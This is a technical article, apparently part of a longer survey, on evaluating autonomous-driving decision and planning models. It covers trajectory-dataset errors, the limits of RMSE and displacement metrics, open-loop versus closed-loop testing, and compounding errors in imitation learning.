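In *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset*, Coifman and Li (2017) conclude that neither cleaning nor interpolation could correct the dataset's errors. In *A New Method for Validating and Generating Vehicle Trajectories* (2022), they compare recorded paths with the original video and find that one truck's recorded position was wrong by up to 7.3 metres. They note that such errors had gone largely undetected in hundreds of studies. For *Partial trajectory method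 to align and validate successive video cameras* (2024), they extracted the vehicles again by hand from part of the Interstate 80 video. They found that the views of neighbouring cameras overlapped, which caused systematic errors in speed and acceleration at all six boundaries between cameras. Their version contains 23% more vehicles than the original.

Newer recordings are much more accurate. Krajewski and colleagues put highD's position error at about one pixel, or 10 centimetres. *Beyond Lanes* (2026) reports average errors of 4.8 centimetres sideways and 22.5 centimetres along the road. Better cameras and software can therefore remove most of this error, but the driver's choice is still not the only right one.

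### Several acceptable answers

In the motorway scene, one careful driver might wait and another might safely pull out at once, but the recording contains only one choice. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two volunteers who met the same situation in a driving simulator. The aggressive driver decided to change lanes while the car ahead was still changing lanes, but the conservative driver waited until it had finished. A model that predicted one driver's choice would be marked wrong if the other driver's choice were used as the label.

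Disagreement between drivers also limits how accurate any model can be. If 70% of drivers in a given situation would stay in their lane and 30% would change lanes, a model that cannot distinguish between the drivers can be right at most 70% of the time. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the errors in Zhang and colleagues' model to the randomness of human driving. Arbabi and colleagues give a similar reason why their own model at first did not exceed 67% accuracy. After they added inputs and excluded some lane changes, it reached up to 92%, which means that much of the earlier error was not due to randomness.

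Sometimes a driver changes lanes for a reason that is missing from the model's inputs. Wang and Gao (2025), in *Lane Change Inconsistencies in the highD Dataset*, studied the site that supplied 37 of highD's 60 recordings. In one direction, cars were on average 0.23 m/s faster just after a lane change than just before it, but in the other they were 0.12 m/s slower. Wang and Gao suspect that some of the slower cars were heading for an exit outside the camera's view. Moving right would then be correct for those drivers but pointless for a car continuing along the motorway, and a model without the destination as an input could not distinguish the two cases.

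The recorded choice may also be unsafe. To stop their model from learning aggressive driving, Arbabi and colleagues kept only lane changes with a time headway of more than two seconds to the vehicles ahead and behind in the left lane. This filtering is sensible for training, but they also tested the model on a held-back part of the filtered data, so its accuracy does not measure how it handles tight gaps.

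### Is the model better than the driver?

If a driver's choice can be unsafe, a model that disagrees with it may be an improvement. Besides the TTC comparison described earlier, Zhang and colleagues measured how much speed the following vehicle in the new lane lost between the start and end of each human lane change. When the human changed lanes but the model's output was "keep", 21.93% of followers lost more than 3% of their speed, compared with 17.37% when the model's output was also to change lanes. They conclude that the model's decisions disturb traffic less.

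At most, the comparison suggests that the model tends to predict "keep" before the more disruptive lane changes. The difference is 4.6 percentage points for speed losses above 3%, but only 1.5 points for losses above 1% and 0.7 points for any loss. Even a 3% loss is mild. A follower travelling at 35 m/s would slow by about 1 m/s, perhaps just by easing off the accelerator.

The samples also seem small. The percentages fit 25 of 114 cases and 66 of 380. If the two groups were alike, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about one time in four. The TTC comparison is somewhat stronger. Its percentages fit 41 of 99 cases and 101 of 322, and a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in sixteen.

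The follower figures may come from a less accurate version of the model than the one that scored 98.66%. The 114 and 380 cases add up to 494 lane changes, a total that also fits the accuracy results, but in those results the model predicted "keep" for only 16 of the 494, not 114.

Even a large and consistent sample would cover only one kind of disagreement, where the driver changed lanes and the model chose to stay. The model also chose to change lanes in 1.09% of the cases where the driver stayed, but Zhang and colleagues did not analyse these because the rate was lower. In these cases, the model would have moved the ego vehicle in front of another vehicle. The same method could not have assessed them, because the driver did not change lanes and so there was no effect on a following vehicle to measure.

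### What the recordings leave out

As in the motorway scene, no recording shows how the option the driver rejected would have turned out. More recordings would add other drivers in similar situations, but would still not show that outcome.

Abandoned lane changes would be some of the most useful evidence, because they show where a driver judged a gap to be too dangerous. Most datasets do not record them as attempts. If a driver drifts towards the line, notices a fast car and moves back without crossing, a rule that works backwards from crossings labels the whole episode as lane keeping. If the car does cross before returning, the filter that Thiemann and colleagues use removes the attempt along with tracking errors, because it discards any lane change within five seconds of another. Huang and colleagues note that studies often neglect failed attempts, although these could improve risk assessment.

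The choice of lane-keeping examples can make this worse. Arbabi and colleagues took theirs from the period just before each lane change, when the drivers were about to move. They acknowledge that their model was trained on few situations in which a lane change would be undesirable or unacceptable.

### How much safety human choices carry

The best defence of these labels is that human drivers rarely crash. Even if one lane change in 100,000 ended in a crash, highD's roughly 11,000 lane changes would probably include none. Nearly all the recorded choices turned out acceptably, so a model trained on them learns which gaps and closing speeds are usually safe. If its choices often differed from the drivers', the difference would need a good explanation.

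A lane change that ends safely was not necessarily a good choice, because the driver behind may have braked to avoid a reckless cut-in. Drivers also keep watching after they decide and can abandon the lane change if the car behind speeds up, an ability that a model does not acquire by copying only the decision.

The human safety record also does not cover the cases where the model disagrees with drivers. Suppose a model matches drivers in 98.66% of its decisions and makes one decision a second. Its safety would depend almost entirely on the other 1.34%. If only one in a thousand of those disagreements led to a crash, the model would crash about every 21 hours, far more often than people do.

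Some of those disagreements are much more informative than others. If another car is alongside, practically every driver would stay in lane, so a model that chooses to change is almost certainly dangerous. A mismatch with one driver is almost no evidence that the model chose badly when drivers would be evenly split.

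## RMSE and displacement error

Some driving decision models output a quantity instead of a choice, such as the number of seconds until a car changes lanes or the path it will follow over the next three seconds. An output like this almost never matches the recording exactly, so testers measure how far off it is. They mostly use four measures:

- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the error, ignoring its sign.
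- Root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error.
- Average displacement error (ADE) is the straight-line distance between the predicted and recorded positions, averaged over all steps of the path. Papers on planners often call it L2 error.
- Final displacement error (FDE) is the same distance at the last step only.

Suppose a predicted path is 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 5 metres from the recorded one after one, two, three and four seconds. Its ADE is 2 metres and its FDE is 5 metres. Its RMSE is 2.7 metres, which is higher than the ADE because squaring gives the largest distance extra weight.

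These measures are not safety margins, even though they are in metres or seconds. An ADE of 0.3 metres, for example, does not show that a planner would always stay close to a good path.

### Averaging over time

Suppose a car drives along the middle of its lane, with 0.8 metres between its side and the lane marking. A tester compares two predicted paths with the recorded one at 100 steps. The steady path is 0.2 metres too far left at every step. The swerving path is 1.0 metre too far left at four steps midway through the drive and matches the recorded path at the other 96.

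| | Steady path | Swerving path |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| MAE | 0.2 m | 0.04 m |
| Error at the last step | 0.2 m | 0 m |
| Largest error | 0.2 m | 1.0 m |

Only the swerving path leaves the lane, yet RMSE rates the two as equal, and MAE and the final error both favour the swerving one. (A real car could not jump a metre sideways between steps, but averaging hides a smooth swerve in the same way.)

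The largest error does distinguish the two paths, but the danger of a swerve, like that of a false positive, depends on what is in the next lane. The tester therefore also has to measure the car's distance from the lane marking and from other vehicles.

### From seconds to metres

Forneris (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Automated Driving*, had 50 people drive on a simulated motorway and trained networks to predict how soon each driver would change lanes, up to four seconds ahead. The best network had an RMSE of 0.51 seconds and an MAE of 0.30 seconds. At 30 m/s, a car travels about 15 metres in 0.51 seconds.

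The risk from such an error depends on how fast other vehicles are approaching. In the motorway scene, the car behind on the left is closing at 5 m/s, so a timing error of 0.51 seconds changes the gap by only 2.6 metres. At 15 m/s, the same error would change it by almost 8 metres.

The RMSE of 0.51 seconds also includes many easy cases. Forneris used equal numbers of windows with and without a lane change, and the network separated the two groups well. If its error was close to zero when no lane change was coming, its RMSE for the lane changes would be about 0.72 seconds, or 22 metres.

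Wirthmüller, Klimke and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting the Time Until a Vehicle Changes the Lane*, measured this difference on highD. Their network predicts two times, one until a change to the left and one until a change to the right. Its overall RMSE was 0.42 seconds. For cars about to move left, the error in the time to the left change was 0.67 seconds, and the equivalent error for cars about to move right was 0.74 seconds. For cars that stayed in lane, the error was 0.10 seconds. For this reason, they warn that the overall RMSE is not always the most suitable measure.

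They also capped all times at seven seconds, which limits the error from a missed lane change. If a car will change lanes in six seconds and the network fails to detect this, it outputs about seven, so the measured error is about one second.

RMSE also discards the sign of an error. When a lane change was 1.2 to 3 seconds away, Forneris's network tended to overestimate the time remaining. A driver-assistance system relying on these estimates would have less time to react than predicted, but underestimates of the same size would give the same RMSE. At three to four seconds, the predictions drifted towards the average, which is common when a model cannot distinguish between several possible outcomes.

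### Averaging over choices

A path that causes a crash can have a lower RMSE than one that avoids it. Suppose a car has stopped in the road, and half of all drivers pass it 3.5 metres to the left and half pass it 3.5 metres to the right. If a model predicts the middle, its path runs straight into the stopped car, but that path is always 3.5 metres from the driver's, so its RMSE is 3.5 metres. If the model always predicts the left, it is exactly right half the time and 7 metres off the other half, so its RMSE is √(49 / 2), or about 4.95 metres.

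This happens because the mean minimises squared error. For any prediction x, the average squared error equals the variance of the drivers' positions plus (x − mean)². The model cannot change the variance, so it scores best by predicting the mean. In this example, the variance is 12.25 and the mean is 0, so the average squared error is 12.25 + x².

The mean position can still cause a collision when drivers don't split evenly between left and right. If 70% of drivers pass on the left, the mean is 1.4 metres left of the stopped car's centre, so two cars 1.8 metres wide would overlap by 0.4 metres.

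ADE does not square the distances, so with an even split, the middle path and both safe paths have the same average error of 3.5 metres.

In a lane-change model, the two groups might be drivers who stay in lane and drivers who move 3.5 metres to the left. The average of their paths ends on the lane line. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to output such averages, so the problem affects the model itself as well as its score. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a planner trained to match one recorded path can blend several valid choices into one. They give the example of a turn across oncoming traffic, where a driver may wait, creep forward or go.

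### Scores that reward carrying on

Over a few seconds, most cars continue what they were doing. Suppose that 2% of test windows contain a complete lane change of 3.5 metres and that the cars stay centred in the rest. A program that always predicts staying in lane would miss every lane change, yet its average final sideways error would be only 7 centimetres, just as the program that always answers "keep" is 99% accurate.

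Two studies found that a popular test of planners had this weakness. The test compares a planner's path for the next three seconds with the human driver's, using nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore.

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng et al., 2023) describes a small network trained without camera images or other sensor data about the road. Its 21 inputs described the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, plus a command to go left, right or straight. The network's average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD and 1.03 metres for UniAD, two much larger planners that use cameras. Zhai and colleagues call their model an "impractical toy" that could not drive on a real road.

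The command contains some information about the path the planner has to predict. Following common practice, Zhai and colleagues set it to "left" or "right" whenever the human driver moved more than 2 metres to that side in the next three seconds. A 3.5-metre lane change can meet this condition, so the command may indicate that the driver is about to change lanes. Without the command, the network's error was still only 0.35 metres.

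The test also measures the collision rate, the share of planned paths that overlap another road user's recorded position. The small network's rate was 0.19%, against 0.14% for VAD, a difference of two or three cases out of 4,819. The check was unreliable. It divided the road into half-metre squares and wrongly flagged about 2% of the human drivers' paths as collisions.

One objection to this result is that the recent path came from a human driver, who had seen the road. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed the recent path and kept only the car's current motion and the command. They also checked for collisions on a finer grid and added a new measure of how often planned paths hit the edge of the road.

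| Planner | Average error | Collisions | Road-edge hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, own motion and command only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD with blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| UniAD, given the car's own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| UniAD, not given the car's own motion | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

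Even driving straight on at the current speed gave a smaller average error than UniAD had without data on the car's own motion. Blank images raised VAD's error by only 0.09 metres, but halving its speed input raised the error from 0.37 to 3.19 metres. VAD evidently relied much more on the car's motion data than on images of the road. Li and colleagues attribute this reliance partly to the dataset, 73.9% of which is straight driving.

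The road-edge measure changes the ranking, because the small network does worse on it than VAD or UniAD. The measure can also mislead. When Li and colleagues gave VAD input indicating that the car was stationary, it planned almost no movement, which halved its road-edge rate but raised its average error to over 6 metres. An optional step in UniAD that moves planned paths away from other road users cut its collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised its road-edge rate from 1.72% to 7.83%.

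A small road test by the carmaker Jidu suggests that these weaknesses matter in a real car. *GAD-Generative Learning for HD Map-Free Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared planners offline and then on public roads in Shanghai. Offline, UniAD's error three seconds ahead was 0.92 metres, against 1.67 metres for Jidu's best planner without its safety layer. On the road, UniAD drove about 0.3 kilometres per intervention by the safety driver, and Jidu's planner about 4.3. The test covered only about 30 kilometres, and it somewhat favoured Jidu's planner because the team had switched off the optimiser that normally corrects UniAD's paths.

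They also varied their planner's inputs. A version without a target speed had an average error of 0.56 metres but passed none of its lane-keeping or turning trials on a closed road. A version with a target speed had a larger average error, 0.63 metres, but passed 80% of the lane-keeping trials and 75% of the turns.

Newer benchmarks rely less on distance from the human path. According to Guan and colleagues, NAVSIM scores plans on real recordings for safety, progress and comfort, Bench2Drive lets the planner drive in a simulator, and WOD-E2E compares plans for rare situations with paths that human raters preferred. The nuScenes error is still used. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports it as a main result, but adds scores from NAVSIM and Bench2Drive and alters the vehicle's speed input to check how much the planner depends on it. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop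 Driving?* (2026) reports that earlier work found no reliable correlation between ADE or FDE and closed-loop driving scores.

### Prediction error and the driving it supports

Displacement error is also the usual score for models that predict how other road users will move. These models affect safety only through the planner that uses their predictions, so a useful score should at least rank them by how well a car drives with each one.

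Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* with eight predictors, ranging from a constant-velocity rule to large neural networks. They paired each predictor with two planners, one simple and one sophisticated, and ran 50 simulated city scenarios for each predictor in each experiment. They measured prediction error on scenarios recorded in the same simulator, so differences between real and simulated traffic cannot explain the results. Their driving score combined safety, speed and smoothness. Because collisions were rare, they measured safety by how often another road user came within a metre of the car.

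ADE on the recorded scenarios did not correlate significantly with the driving score for either planner. For the sophisticated planner, larger errors even tended to accompany higher driving scores.

Tran and colleagues then measured ADE while each predictor was in use, by comparing its forecasts with what the other road users went on to do. This "dynamic" ADE correlated strongly with the driving score for both planners. They attribute the difference to a "dynamics gap". A forecast influences the planner, the planner moves the car, and other road users respond to the car, so the traffic differs from one predictor to another. The recording of the motorway scene contains only the case in which the ego vehicle stays in lane, where a forecast that the fast car on the left will hold its speed is correct. If the planner uses that forecast to pull out, the fast car may slow because its driver brakes,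 and the forecast becomes wrong.

By their calculation, the dynamics gap accounts for 77.0% of the mismatch between ADE and driving performance with the simple planner and 70.3% with the sophisticated one. By the same calculation, another change, scoring predictors by the best of several paths, accounts for 70% with the simple planner. The two figures for that planner add up to well over 100%, so they are not shares of a whole. The correlations are also uncertain because there are only eight predictors. Still, the change from no significant correlation to a strong one is good evidence that the reactions of other road users matter.

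Displacement error also doesn't measure how long a prediction takes. When the sophisticated planner ran in real time, the constant-velocity rule took a millisecond per prediction and had a driving score of 0.753. HiVT, a neural network that accounts for the map and nearby road users, took 24 milliseconds and scored 0.616, because the planner had less time left to plan. When the researchers slowed the simulation to give the planner thirty times as long, HiVT's score rose to 0.753, close to the constant-velocity rule's 0.761.

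*Closing the Loop* (2025) continues this line of work by pairing newer predictors, including smaller versions of them, with several planners.

### Best-of-several error

A common remedy is to let the predictor output several paths, usually six, and score only the one closest to the path the driver took. The resulting measures are minADE and minFDE. This solves the problem of averaging over choices. For the stopped car, a predictor that outputs both the left and the right path has zero error whichever way the driver goes.

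minADE counts only the predicted path closest to the true one, so the other paths don't affect the score, however wrong they are. Suppose a predictor offers six paths for the fast car on the left. In five it stays in its lane, and in one it cuts in front of the ego vehicle. If the car stays in its lane, minADE is close to zero, but a cautious planner might already have braked for the cut-in. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) raises the same problem for a pedestrian on the pavement, where an unlikely path across the road can force the vehicle to react.

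When a system must also detect other road users, minADE covers only those it detects. The metric does not count false detections, and detecting more real cars can make it worse. *Divide and Merge* (2025) presents a system that beat UniAD by 8.1% for cars on a measure that does count false detections, but did not improve on UniAD's minADE. According to the paper, cars that are hard to detect are also harder to predict, so including them raises the average error.

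In Tran and colleagues' experiments, minADE reflected driving performance better than ADE did, especially with the simple planner. With the sophisticated planner, larger errors still accompanied better driving. minADE is even less suitable for evaluating a planner's own output, because the car can follow only one path and the tester cannot choose it afterwards.

### Likelihood scores

If a predictor outputs a probability for every possible position, the tester can use the negative log-likelihood, described earlier for lane-change probabilities. Lower scores are better. For the stopped car, a single broad bell curve centred on the middle scores about 2.7 at best, while two narrow peaks, one on each side with a spread of half a metre, score about 0.9. A single narrow peak on the left would score about 49, because it gives almost no probability to the path on the right, which half of drivers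 take. Unlike best-of-several error, this score also penalises a predictor for putting too much probability on paths that nobody takes.

The score still gives every case the same weight. Suppose cars cut in 2% of the time, but a predictor puts the chance at 0.1%. This twentyfold underestimate worsens its average score by only about 0.04. If its typical error in locating the cars that stay in lane is 28 centimetres instead of 30, it gains about 0.07. It would therefore score better overall than a predictor that estimated the chance of a cut-in correctly but had the 30-centimetre error.

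### Errors weighted by their effect on the planner

Planner-aware metrics give more weight to errors that would change what the ego vehicle does. Suppose one predictor is off by 3 metres for a distant lorry and 1 metre for the car behind on the left, while another is off by 1 metre for the lorry and 2 metres for the car. The second has the lower average error, 1.5 metres against 2. If the lorry's position hardly affects the plan and its error gets a weight of 0.01, the weighted averages are about 1.0 metre for the first predictor and 2.0 metres for the second, so the first now ranks higher.

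The designer has to choose how to set the weights. Tran and colleagues describe one metric, Planning KL Divergence, that measures how much an error changes the ego vehicle's plan, and another that gives more weight to road users who provoke a stronger reaction. A metric tied to one planner will give little weight to an error about a vehicle that the planner wrongly ignores. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) therefore argues that a metric should penalise catastrophic errors more than harmless ones without relying on a particular planner.

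Weighting accounts for how much each error matters, but the errors are still measured against traffic that reacted to a different driver. Tran and colleagues tried a simple form of weighting, counting only errors about road users who might affect the plan. This improved the correlation coefficient between prediction accuracy and driving performance by 0.17 for the simple planner and 0.20 for the sophisticated one. Measuring ADE with the predictor in use improved it by 0.77 and 1.16, but this requires a car that is driving on the predictor's forecasts, so a tester cannot do it from a recording.

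## Errors that change what the model sees next

When a model drives, its earlier actions determine where the car is when it chooses each new action, so a small error can lead to larger ones.

### How a small error grows

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s in the middle of its lane, with 0.8 metres between its side and the lane marking. A steering error turns it half a degree to the left.

1. The car drifts left at about 26 centimetres per second.
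2. After two seconds, it is half a metre off centre and still heading for the marking. Human drivers usually correct a drift before this point, so the training data contain few such scenes.
3. The model is more likely to make a mistake in an unfamiliar scene, so it may steer back too little.
4. After three seconds, the side of the car reaches the marking. This scene is even rarer in the training data, and the next error may be larger again.

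An offline test scores every output from the human driver's position. It would record the first error as half a degree, and the rest of the sequence would not occur because the model's outputs do not move the car.

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the model encounters in use. A new city or bad weather can cause one, but here the model's own driving causes it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give a similar example of a car that gradually drifts off the road, and note that training data contain few examples of recovery.

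### The cost of a mistake over a whole drive

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) calculates how much this feedback can worsen the performance of a model that copies an expert for T steps. In the situations the expert meets, the model makes a mistake with an average probability of ε per step. Each step is scored from 0, if it goes well, to 1, if it goes as badly as possible.

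If mistakes had no effect on later steps, their expected number would be εT. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 0.1, or one mistake in every ten drives. With feedback, the limit is much higher:

- Until its first mistake, the model has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the kind of situation where ε applies. The chance of a first mistake at some point in the drive is therefore at most εT, or 0.1.
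- After that mistake, the model may be in situations that the expert never met, where ε gives no information. In the worst case everything goes wrong from then on, which costs at most T, or 100.
- The expected extra cost is therefore at most εT × T = εT², or 10.

When a driving model's errors change what it sees next, the same error rate can lead to a hundred times as much total error as it would without this feedback. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the total error without feedback, but quadruples the upper limit on total error with it.

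The cost reaches the full 10 only if the mistakes come at the very start of the drive. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes a case where the model is equally likely to go wrong at every step and never recovers from its first mistake. With the same numbers, the expected cost is about 4.9. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that in some problems the extra cost does grow with T².

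A high accuracy figure therefore guarantees very little. Zhang and colleagues' lane-change model disagreed with human drivers in 1.34% of cases. Over 100 decisions, εT² would be 134, which is more than the highest possible cost of 100, so the theorem would not rule out a drive that goes wrong from beginning to end. (Some of those disagreements were probably not mistakes. The argument above also assumes an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation, which human drivers do not.)

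The theorem gives a worst case, and the extra cost grows more slowly if mistakes are easy to undo. Let u be the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most uεT. Here ε is the error rate in the situations that the model itself reaches, which an offline test does not measure. An expert could bring the drifting car back to the centre within a few steps, so u might be 5 and the bound 0.5. If the car has just pulled out in front of a much faster one, even an expert may be unable to prevent a crash, and u can be as large as the cost of the whole remaining drive.

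The growth also depends on what the expert's driving covers. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, distinguish three cases:

- In the easy case, the model is capable of reproducing the expert exactly, so enough data can bring ε down to zero.
- In the hard case, it is not, and the expert never visits some of the situations that the model reaches. Growth with T² is then unavoidable unless the expert gives further guidance.
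- In the middle case, the model still cannot match the expert, but the expert visits every situation at least occasionally. If the model reaches no situation more than C times as often as the expert does, the extra cost is at most CuεT. With C = 20 and u = 1, that is 2 in the example.

Motorway recordings may belong to the middle case for small drifts, which are common, and to the hard case for a car straddling the lane line with a fast vehicle just behind it.

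Spencer and colleagues also found that plain copying did very well on the standard benchmarks for imitation learning. They conclude that these benchmarks belong to the easy case, so success on them is weak evidence about driving.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues propose a training method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which adds the missing situations to the data:

1. The expert drives, and the developers train a model on the recording.
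2. The model drives, and the developers record the situations it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action they would have taken.
4. The developers add the new examples to the old ones, train the model again on all of them and return to step 2.

After the first round, the training data would include examples of the car half a metre off centre, labelled "steer right". Ross and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough rounds produce a model whose extra loss grows with T instead of T².

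DAgger was tested on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A simple controller steered the kart from a small image of the game, five times a second. When the controller was trained only on a human player's laps, more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all similar and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, which added one lap per round, after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off.

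In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A controller trained only on its play often got stuck up against obstacles, where it had no examples. DAgger's later rounds included those positions, and the controller learned to get out of them.

DAgger is harder to use with human drivers. According to *HG-DAgger*, people need to feel how the vehicle responds to control it well, but in basic DAgger the car never carries out the action they choose. If control switches between the person and the model, the person may perceive this as a delay in the controls and start to drive differently. Letting a half-trained model make mistakes on a public road would also be dangerous. Developers can avoid both problems by running the model in a simulator and having a program label the situations. Yang and colleagues describe several recent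 driving systems in which a stronger "teacher" model guides a student model in situations the student reached by itself.

### Copying the previous action

Some models have a low offline error because they rely on a shortcut that fails as soon as they drive. Suppose a driver brakes once, for five seconds, during a 100-second drive, and a model makes ten decisions a second. If the model always repeats the driver's previous action, it is wrong only twice in 1,000 decisions, when the braking starts and when it stops, so it is 99.8% accurate. If it controlled the car, it would repeat its own previous action instead, so it would never start to brake.

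A model that relies partly on this shortcut can get stuck in the opposite way. Spencer and colleagues describe a car approaching a yellow light. If the model brakes by mistake, its next input shows that it has just braked. In the training data, drivers who had just braked nearly always kept braking, so the model brakes again.

Ross and colleagues cite a calculation by Kääriäinen that quantifies this effect. A program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before, and errs once in a thousand steps when the previous item is correct. Over 100 steps, it makes 0.1 mistakes on average if it always receives the correct previous item. The average rises to about 4.7 if it receives its own previous output, because each mistake makes the following outputs wrong as well, until a second mistake happens to cancel the first.

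de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a camera view that includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model trained on these images can predict braking very well from the light, although the light is an effect of braking and not its cause. With the dashboard covered, the model has to learn from the pedestrian ahead. It now has less information but drives better.

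They tested this idea on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. For each, they trained two networks on the same demonstrations. The only difference was that one network's input included the previous action, which appeared in the games as a small symbol on the screen. Both networks had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but the one given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform the task as well as the other, or never did. In Pong, it scored worse when it played, even though its error on held-out demonstrations was lower.

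They also reproduce results from Wang and colleagues' study of driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A model that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 (lower is better). When the models drove, however, the one that received the path covered only about half as much distance as the other and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4) and more interventions (2.9 against 1.3). The collision counts have wide margins (±5.7 and ±2.6), but the model with the worse offline score did better on every driving measure.

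To find out which inputs a model should rely on, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could work with any subset of them. They then ran it with different subsets and kept the subset that earned the highest reward. This took tens of trial runs on the two control tasks. A variant that used expert labels needed far fewer of them than DAgger. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a method that needs no trial runs, because it assumes that the previous action is the misleading input.

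Spencer and colleagues disagree with the causal explanation. They argue that there was no hidden cause to confuse the model in these experiments, because it could observe everything that influenced the expert. They say plain copying would find the right rule if it had unlimited data covering every situation. In their view, the model learned to rely on an input that shifts sharply once the model is in control. The dispute matters for choosing a remedy, but on either account a model can perform better on recorded data while its driving gets worse.

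### Other drivers respond too

Many lane changes are safe only if the driver behind slows down. In the motorway scene, the car behind on the left is 35 metres away and closing at 5 m/s when the ego vehicle crosses the line. If the ego vehicle holds its speed, the driver behind can avoid a collision by slowing at less than 0.4 m/s², which hardly requires the brakes.

The five dangerous decisions of Model B, the example described earlier, leave far less room. The car behind is 15 metres away and closing at 10 m/s. The deceleration it needs to avoid a collision is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the remaining gap.

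| The driver behind starts to brake | Gap left | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 15 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| After half a second | 10 m | 5 m/s² |
| After one second | 5 m | 10 m/s² |

Braking at 10 m/s² is about the limit for a good car on a dry road, so half a second of inattention could cause a collision. A recording in which nobody pulled out cannot show whether the driver would have braked in time.

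Recordings of other lane changes show how drivers behind usually respond, but those lane changes are not a random sample, because drivers tend to pull out when they expect the car behind to make room. Drivers may respond differently to a model that chooses different gaps.

A simulation built from the recording still has this problem if the other cars only repeat their recorded motion, which is known as log replay. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, warn that such a simulation quickly diverges from reality when the planner acts differently from the human driver. If the model pulls out where the human stayed in lane, the replayed car behind drives into it, even if a real driver would have slowed. If the driver behind braked when the human pulled out, the replayed car brakes at the same moment even if the model stays in lane.

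Replayed traffic can also penalise cautious driving. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *LaWanle* that cars behind a cautious ego vehicle often run into it in AlpaSim, a simulator with replayed traffic.

### Turns that models plan well and drive badly

In November 2026, Gao and colleagues published direct evidence of how much feedback matters. Leading driving models scored almost as well as human drivers on NAVSIM, which evaluates each plan separately, but the models often failed to make an ordinary right-angle turn when they drove. Gao and colleagues built a benchmark called LaWanle from 269 such turns in three simulators that recreate real recorded drives.

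Four of the tested models have NAVSIM results that can be compared with their closed-loop results. On 2,406 NAVSIM samples in which the human driver was turning, 86 to 95% of the models' plans succeeded. To succeed, a plan had to turn at least half as far as the driver did within four seconds, without causing a collision, leaving the road, driving against traffic or running a red light. In closed loop, the same models passed 9 to 68% of the turns, even though the rule was more lenient and allowed them to run red lights.

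The closed-loop task is longer, which explains part of the gap. About half of the NAVSIM samples begin when the car is already turning, while the closed-loop test covers the whole turn, from 20 metres before the junction to 5 metres past it. If a turn took three four-second plans in a row and each succeeded independently, success rates of 86 to 95% per plan would give 64 to 86% per turn. Of the four models' twelve closed-loop results, eleven are below that range.

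The table gives the percentage of turns passed by six published models and by one that Gao and colleagues trained themselves.

| Model | AlpaSim (57 turns) | Odyssey (113 turns) | HUGSIM (99 turns, 8 starts each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 4.3 | 9.2 | 57.1 |
| AutoVLA | 18.6 | 12.9 | 41.9 |
| DrivoR | 13.2 | 37.8 | 54.3 |
| WA-JEPA | 8.9 | 33.3 | 68.1 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66.0 | 28.2 | 41.9 |
| garage | 54.2 | 40.6 | 51.3 |
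| Gao and colleagues' model | 75.9 | 56.4 | 46.6 |
| Recorded human drive | 100 | 89.4 | 88.0 |

The models' ranking changes from one simulator to another. WA-JEPA passed the most turns on HUGSIM but fewer than one in ten on AlpaSim. Five of the models have a "home" simulator, on which their developers trained them or reported results. These models passed an average of 64% of the turns there, but only 36% on the other two simulators. The HUGSIM figures are uncertain because the turns come from only 22 places, and just 4 of the 21 differences between pairs of models are statistically clear.

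In most failures, the car left the road or hit something beside it. Only about a tenth were collisions with other vehicles in which the model was at fault. DrivoR, WA-JEPA, garage and Gao and colleagues' model passed 33 to 56% of the turns on Odyssey but 87 to 91% of straight stretches of the same length. When the route required a lane change before a junction, DrivoR made it cleanly in 2 of 32 cases, garage in 7 of 19 and Gao and colleagues' model in 10 of 40, though each model had only one run.

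### A few degrees at the junction

A model can make large errors more often when it drives. In AlpaSim junctions, garage's plan strayed more than a metre from the human path in 2 to 3% of frames when it planned from the human driver's positions, and in 12% when it planned from positions it had reached by itself.

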